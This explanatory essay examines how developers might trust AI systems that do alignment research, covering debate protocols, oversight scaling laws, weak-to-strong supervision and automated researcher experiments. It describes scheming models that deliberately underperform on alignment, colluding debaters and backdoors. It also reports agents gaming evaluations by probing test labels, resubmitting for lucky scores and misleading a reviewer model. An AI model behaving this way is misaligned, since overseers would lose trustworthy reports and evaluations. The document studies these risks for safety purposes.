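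Some kinds of research are easier to evaluate from their output alone than others. Carlsmith is most optimistic about "number-go-up" work, which is judged by whether some measurement improved. He is also fairly optimistic about "normal science", such as biology or physics, where experiments and mathematics constrain ideas even without a single score. He puts much of alignment research in this category, including attempts to find hidden objectives in models. Alignment research has an advantage over biology because researchers can inspect and rerun a model at computer speed.

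He worries most about "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it before they have to rely on it. His examples from alignment include identifying new threats, judging methods that nobody can test yet and putting together an overall case for safety. Einstein's relativity, though profound, doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy and long-range forecasting do count, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement in both.

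Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. AI researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which methods, such as debate between AIs, help people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first trusted AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the safety case for it would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. People would therefore need to be able to make at least some of these judgements before they had AI help they could trust.

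Commercial pressure should help somewhat, because companies also want AI that can do fuzzy tasks such as designing products and planning business strategy. But a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research can be judged only by fallible humans. Mistakes also do less harm in capabilities research, where a failed training run usually wastes only money and time.

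In a chain of verifiers, judging research by how it was produced can't always replace checking the research itself. If people have good grounds to trust Agent N, they can give its research some credit for that reason. But if Agent N+1 proposes a method for proving its own safety, Agent N can't accept the method on the grounds that Agent N+1 seems trustworthy, since Agent N is still trying to determine whether Agent N+1 can be trusted.

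### Whether a good record elsewhere carries over

Developers might hope to trust an AI's alignment research because of its success in other fields. If an AI had solved old puzzles in physics and designed drugs that worked, it could clearly do more than write plausible-sounding text, and developers might see no reason to expect its alignment research to be bad.

Sceptics argue that training rewards different things in physics and in alignment research. Wrong predictions in physics fail when tested, so training rewards the AI for being right. When nobody can check an answer about alignment, training rewards whatever the evaluators like, including answers that fit biases they share. An AI that learns to be right about physics could therefore still learn to give alignment answers that are only persuasive.

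An AI's track record on checkable problems can't show whether it seeks the truth everywhere or only where someone can check, because both kinds of AI would do equally well. Clean records from AIs too weak to seize power have the same flaw when used as evidence of loyalty. A track record on checkable problems is still good evidence of ability, so it rules out an AI that is too weak to do the research.

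A better test uses questions that the AI's usual evaluators can't judge but someone else can. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are hard for laypeople and easy for specialists, or research finished after the model's training data end. Suppose an AI that seeks the truth everywhere gets 80 percent of such questions right, one that aims to please gets 40 percent, and developers start out thinking the two equally likely. If the AI they test gets 16 out of 20 right, the odds that it is the truth-seeking kind rise by a factor of about 800, and the probability rises from 50 to 99.9 percent. This assumes that its answers are independent.

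This figure applies only to questions like those in the test. Carlsmith proposes that developers train an AI on the easiest problems, test it on somewhat harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly test this prediction, because that would require judging answers that people can't judge. They see two ways forward, either a much better theory of how training generalizes or a better way to evaluate answers to the hard questions. The tests developers can check are still worth running, because a failure on them would be a useful warning.

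An AI's record in biology might also come too late. Carlsmith notes that companies may automate AI development before they automate biology, so by the time an AI has a good record in biology, it could be far more capable, and more likely to scheme, than the AI they needed to trust. A scheming AI would also make the comparison between fields misleading, because it could do excellent work in biology and deliberately underperform only in alignment, where its failures would look like the result of the subject's ordinary difficulty.

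## Debate and other ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model

A weak verifier can often recognize a flaw once it is pointed out, so developers could have another strong system look for mistakes in the successor's work. They could also break a hard question into pieces that the verifier can answer. Both ideas belong to scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger model accurately.

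### A debate, move by move

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through zero-sum debates in front of a judge. Two equally capable systems receive the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose Agent N has to judge whether Agent N+1 behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching. The evidence is 2,000 long transcripts, more than Agent N can study closely. Alice says the behaviour is the same. Bob disagrees and points to transcript 1,412, in which Agent N+1 copied its own weights to another server. Alice replies that the operator had asked for a backup. Bob replies that the request covered only the customer database. They now disagree only about the content of one message, so Agent N reads it. If the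 message mentions only the database, Bob wins.

The judge might have sided with Bob after his first statement and with Alice after her reply. So the debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. Alice also can't abandon the backup story and try a different defence, because a debater that switches arguments loses. This keeps the debate on a single path through a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints.

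If Alice wins, the judge learns that the best objection Bob raised failed. That is good evidence that no better objection exists, but only if Bob was capable and trying to win.

The result of each debate is used as a reward in training. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, so both systems should learn to be honest. Neither has to defend an assigned side, so both may give the same answer. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

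### Why a short debate could settle a large question

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a program, H, that can quickly decide simple questions. If one system may show H a piece of evidence, H can settle any question in NP, such as whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. With an opponent who may reply, it can settle questions of this form:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In words, is there a statement x about the question q that survives every possible reply y? Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

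A counting example shows how debate lets a judge check a claim about more transcripts than it could read. Suppose Alice says that 37 of 1,048,576 transcripts contain an attempt to switch off monitoring, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to give a figure for each half of the transcripts, say 20 and 17. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single transcript. The judge only has to check 20 additions and read that transcript to catch a false total.

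The theorem, which Irving and colleagues describe as an analogy, assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the simple questions and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under the original rules, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent that may use exponentially many.

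The experiment in the 2018 paper was far simpler. An image classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The liar had to name its false digit at the start, and when it could instead change that digit during the debate, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 percent.

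### Breaking the question into pieces

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which, unlike debate, has no opponent, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person who can't answer a question breaks it into subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the AI eventually approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of that person.

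Agent N could take the person's place in the chain of trust. To find out how the successor behaves when unobserved, Agent N might ask which transcripts show the successor believing it is unobserved, what it did in each, and what it did in similar situations when it knew it was being observed. Copies of Agent N could split these questions further until each concerned a single passage.

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Models trained this way learned them almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments provide no evidence about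 whether people, or Agent N, could split up a real research question.

Debate has an advantage over amplification, where the weaker party has to think of the right subquestions. Wentworth objected that a weak judge often doesn't know what to ask. In debate, Bob chooses what to challenge, and he is as capable as Alice.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob can challenge the right step only if he can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and improved the rules as problems came up, but they couldn't fix one problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

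In the standard example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it isn't prime, but no known practical method finds its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten more. After six rounds of guessing, he has about one chance in a million of having chosen the false claim every time.

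A safety argument could have the same structure. Suppose Bob knows from the training data that somebody planted a backdoor in Agent N+1, but can't find the phrase that triggers it. Alice sorts all possible inputs into categories and says each is safe. If the judge requires Bob to name the unsafe category, Alice wins with a false argument. But if the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere", Bob can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

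The 2023 rules avoid the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person can check. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument written this way can be far too long to produce, even when a version that an AI could check is short.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

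In a simplified one-round version, suppose that Alice's claim has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a part and says that his estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten parts were true, she would gain 0.1 every time. Over many debates, Alice therefore scores higher with honest arguments than with obfuscated ones, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

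The full version repeats this over several rounds. In each round, Alice can also earn a reward by showing that Bob's new figures are inconsistent with his previous one. After the last round, the judge checks a small claim directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated, using computing power comparable to hers.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of 100 parts to be true has a ρ of 100, because one error is enough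 to change the conclusion, and an error can be certain to occur somewhere even if each part has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

This is a problem for a verifier because the claim that a successor has no backdoor anywhere is naturally of the second kind. If Alice can't find a stable way to argue for it, she loses even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. This error is on the safe side, but developers can't reach a verdict with a method that rejects most true safety claims.

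Training with d rounds also takes roughly ρᵈ debates before the reward gives the debaters a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if ρ is 100. The upper bound on the compute Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies that bound by about 84 million, though he might need less compute than the bound allows.

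The guarantees are also averages over many questions, while the decision to approve a successor depends on a single question. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will produce it. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors later found the error and fixed it.

### What happens with real models

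Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opposing view. Judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But this comparison favours debate, since a consultant that could choose its answer would be wrong less often. Many of the gains came from tests in which the debaters could read a passage and the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, the gains were small or absent.

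*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. The scoring gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

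The critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. The judge's score rose by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on logic puzzles, by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 14.0 for one pair of Qwen models on programming (7.3 with a simpler prompt). The score barely changed for a smaller pair of Qwen models (−0.2) and a pair of OpenAI's open models (+1.4). Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing false acceptance, in which the judge approves a wrong answer. This error matters most to a verifier, and it fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

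Elasky and colleagues find that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two cases where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and summarized the objection instead. The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

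Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit. The back-and-forth, which in theory makes debate powerful, made no measurable difference. However, they used clear-cut tasks, where one good counterexample can end the discussion, and they didn't test whether rebuttals help in training.

Other work from 2026 raises doubts about the judge. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might judge arguments by what they already believed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' prior beliefs as well as their accuracy, and found the result stated in its title. If that result holds up, success with human judges is a poor guide to how well Agent N would judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about debate in general. Its prompts fix a debater's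 evidence and conclusion and specify the style separately, so the effect of wording can be studied while the facts stay the same.

A weak judge may find it easier to follow two models that work through their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this format did 6.3 percent better than debate on average with the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse with stronger ones. The result comes from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The format would also be risky for judging a successor, because two scheming models could easily reach a consensus.

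### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances depend on the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the rating of the model it oversees. If the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11.

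This is only the default, because a model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, which is based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues expect a model's game rating to stay flat until it is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once it plays as well as anyone can. The slope of that line can differ between the overseer and the model trying to evade oversight. If the overseer's slope is steeper, an overseer that is 400 points behind in general rating might be much less than 400 points behind in the game.

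They had language models play four games against one another, fitted lines to the results and estimated the chance of successful oversight across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
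| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has a clear lead over the other games partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50 percent of the time, while an overseer that acted at random would almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on some sets of debate questions, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

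These estimates already assume the best number of oversight steps between the first overseer and the target. If both game ratings rise point for point with general ability, the formula of Engels and colleagues for the chance that all n steps succeed simplifies to:

P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Δ is the total capability gap, and A is the overseer's advantage, in rating points, over an opponent of equal general ability. The table compares an even game (A = 0) across a gap of 400 points with a game that strongly favours the overseer (A = 800) across a gap of 1,200. The chance of success in a single step is the same in both.

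| Number of steps | Even game, gap of 400 | Game favouring the overseer, gap of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 83.1% |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | 80.9% |
| 24 | Under 0.1% | 72.8% |

In an even game, taking smaller steps lowers the chance of success, because an overseer has only a 50 percent chance of beating its equal and each extra step is another chance to lose. In the second game, an overseer beats its equal about 99 percent of the time, so adding steps to narrow each gap helps until the remaining 1 percent risk at each step outweighs the benefit of adding more. This risk corresponds to the fixed risk in the earlier model of the chain. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for about every 174 points of the total gap.

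Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps rises as the gap widens for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best beyond that range. Even with the best number of steps, the chance of success generally falls as the target gets stronger.

The figures are rough. Researchers told the models to misbehave, and most of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once the previous overseer has won. Catching escape attempts is useful, but researchers would still need to build an aligned model.

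### Using debate to judge a successor

Elasky and colleagues' finding means the critic needs to be better than the judge, which creates a dilemma for the verifier. Once Agent N+1 is more capable than Agent N or any human, the only critics that clearly qualify are copies of Agent N+1. If the successor is scheming, both debaters, Alice and Bob, might want the judge to approve it. Debate rewards each of them for exposing the other, which is a good defence against models that care about winning, but a model with a hidden long-term aim might accept losing some debates. Engels and colleagues mention that advanced debaters could work together to deceive the judge, but leave this outside their analysis. Agent N could act as the critic instead, but this would lose most of the critic's advantage.

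Even with honest debaters, the small questions that a debate ends on may be hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. The judge in the transcript debate only had to read a message, but this question is fuzzy, and a wrong answer could undermine every assessment that relies on the experiment. They think splitting up the problem is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

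The judge then has to combine the separate answers. In the counting example, it only had to add them. In an overall safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the probabilities are correlated, since ten experiments may all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such answers. Irving and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2018. They suggested that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they were confident in this only when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition.

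Prover-estimator debate does somewhat better, because Bob states how likely each combination of answers is and can therefore express that several subclaims would probably fail together. But its last step compares one of his probabilities with a judge's ruling on whether a small claim is true, and nobody can make such a ruling on how much the failure of one experiment should lower confidence in nine others.

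Debaters could tell the judge when they can't answer a question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. For example, if the debate is about whether an experiment is relevant, one debater, Alice, might argue that nobody can yet say, and her opponent, Bob, would have to produce evidence that settles the matter. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that the method became useless, but they might miss a debate that ended in a confident verdict when it should have ended in an admission of ignorance.

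## Experiments in which weaker models train or align stronger ones

Debate is meant to make a weak judge more accurate. Developers could instead train the stronger model on the weak judge's judgements, mistakes included, and hope that it learns the intended behaviour without copying the mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision.

The method comes from OpenAI's Superalignment project, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues first tested it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They hoped to draw on what the strong model had already learned in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal sense of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak teacher's labels then only have to indicate which knowledge people want the model to use, without teaching it to judge code.

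In the experiments, a small AI model stands in for the human judge. Researchers train it on correct answers and have it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, then trains on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is:

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

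Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of a test right, and the larger student model gets 90 percent after training on true labels. If the student gets 75 percent after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points in the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0, so the method works only if the student fails to learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

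Even a PGR of 1 would leave one answer in ten wrong in this example. Calculating PGR also requires the true labels, so researchers can measure it only on tasks that somebody can already check.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Their results varied a lot between tasks:

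| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but over 40% across some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
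| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

On the language datasets, rewarding the strong model for confident predictions raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the gap between the weak and strong models was widest. But results were worst for predicting human preferences, the task closest to alignment because developers use models trained on it to train chatbots.

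The chess experiment was a small version of the chain of trust. A weak model labelled puzzles to train a larger one, which did the same for the next, through two intermediate models to the largest. The largest model did better this way than when the weakest one taught it directly. The same procedure gave only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues think this difference makes sense because chess was the only task where the PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened. As in the earlier model of the chain, small steps help when wide gaps do disproportionate harm.

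Students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the true labels. But larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did.

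Burns and colleagues give two reasons why superhuman models might be harder to teach than the students in these experiments. First, superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may easily copy human mistakes. The students may not have learned to imitate small language models in the same way. Second, the students were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks. There is no comparable text for tasks beyond human ability, so a model's knowledge of them may be harder to draw out.

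The research group EleutherAI replicated the basic effect by having a half-billion-parameter Qwen model teach Llama 3 8B. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most of the group's attempts to strengthen the effect failed. Rewarding confidence beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. EleutherAI concluded that even if a model happens to generalize in the right direction, someone still has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

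*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains mathematically how a weak teacher can draw out what a student already knows. In this account, the student learns the teacher's task and keeps its knowledge of other tasks that the teacher knows nothing about. This is only partly reassuring for a verifier, since a student might keep unwanted aims in the same way as useful skills.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) provides some older, ambiguous evidence of such a problem. Students usually became more harmless than their teachers, but their scores on a measure of deceiving the teacher rose with the capability gap. The paper acknowledges that part of this rise may come from a larger share of wrong labels in the areas the student knew about, rather than from active deception.

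### Agents that search for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. The Qwen models' main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which plain training had done worst in 2023. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings. A separate server held the true test labels and returned a PGR for each set of predictions.

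Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This improvement is very large, even considering that the agents had more time and could invent new methods. The two researchers were adjusting existing methods and, at eight hours a day, would have worked 112 hours in total.

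The agents did much better when each got a different starting point, even a vague one such as reweighting the training data. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human score.

Several of the successful methods relied heavily on the student's judgments. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained student to pick the better reply, using several wordings of the question and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example and used Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's judgment, so the student's judgment mostly decided the label where the teacher was unreliable. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate true from false, and gave more weight to examples where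 this pattern matched the teacher's label.

Trusting the stronger student's judgment works well for chat preferences, where it knows more than its weaker teacher and has no reason to mislead anyone. It would be a bad way to find out whether the student is scheming, because a scheming student's judgment would be least trustworthy on that question.

The agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used in their search, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still double the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method depended on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

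Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, since they had tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two replies. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method with the PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method with the PGR of 0.97 would do on a production model.

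The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score went up, which revealed the true label. On maths, an agent bypassed the teacher and used the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On code, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified these entries.

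Even the honest entries benefited from information that a real verifier would not have. Agents could submit unlimited predictions and use the test scores to choose between methods, so the true labels guided the search even though the student never trained on them. Nobody would have such labels for the most important questions about a superhuman successor, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show that a method found on one task may not work on another.

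### Repairing known alignment failures

The ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, which include sycophancy and deception, come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers chose failures that public benchmarks can score, so that no fallible reviewer would have to decide whether a remedy worked. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

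The agents repaired models that had only two to seven billion parameters and were much weaker than the agents themselves. These experiments therefore test whether AI can do alignment research, not whether a weak model can align a strong one. The agents had to find methods that did not copy good behaviour from themselves or any other stronger model.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how far a method moved the model from its original score toward a perfect score, as a percentage of the gap between the two. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 80, 80 and 5 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 55 percent but a geometric mean of 32 percent. The agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure.

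For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the score on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the automated audits.

Using several benchmarks at once was important. One team of agents used only one benchmark when trying to reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a related benchmark the agents hadn't used, and it made the model worse on another.

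After the repairs, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the study's check on general ability because, at this sample size, a drop has to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

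Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

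As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they couldn't fix an idea that failed. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The agents saw each method's results before proposing the next, and their figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a standard error of two points, the highest score would on average be about five points too high.

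A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). Only one of the flagged methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

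The real number could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation or report only its most favourable runs.

### A weaker Claude aligns a stronger one

One experiment in the August study comes closer than the others to the step from Agent N to Agent N+1. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version, or checkpoint, of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability, and the checkpoint scores 158. The checkpoint had received some initial training that included examples relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

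Sonnet 5 could create training examples but could not change the training method. An automated audit scored each attempt on ten kinds of misbehaviour together, because fixing one can make another worse. Chen and colleagues rejected attempts that significantly worsened any of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it show more awareness that it was being tested.

The rule about refusals matters because a model can look safer just by refusing more. In a similar experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 points but broke this rule. The best attempt that passed every check scored less than 22.

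Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with two published recipes for open models, which used about 300,000 and over 1.4 million preference comparisons. In its summary, Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure but does not explain the calculation. This comparison is hard to interpret because production training presumably must do much more than reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour.

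The experiment is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can quickly find training data that improves a stronger model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that Sonnet 5 could judge whether the repaired model was safe to deploy, because its task was only to raise a score.

The capability gap was also only two points, so this success doesn't show whether the method would work across a wider one. In the 2023 chess experiments, plain training worked across small gaps but recovered almost nothing across large ones. The index also doesn't show which of the two models was better at recognizing a test.

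In the Opus experiment, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself, and the reported 65 percent was the best result from more than 50 attempts. In the main experiments on small models, Chen and colleagues had kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and used the audit as a separate final test. An audit with varied conversations is harder to exploit than a fixed list of questions, but Sonnet 5 could still have found examples that happened to suit this particular audit. If Anthropic did not tune the released model to the same audit, the real difference between the two versions may be larger than seven points.

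The checkpoint's earlier training makes it hard to know how much Sonnet 5 contributed. In a separate test on sycophancy in a small model, agents limited to ordinary supervised training closed only 4.5 percent of the gap, even though they could create any data they liked. Agents that could also change the training method closed 26.4 percent. With Opus, new data alone produced a large improvement. The earlier training may already have taught Opus most of the desired behaviour, so a few thousand examples were enough to bring it out. A larger model might also learn more from each example. Running the experiment on a checkpoint with no alignment training would help separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so others can repeat the work on open models, but only Anthropic can repeat it on Opus.

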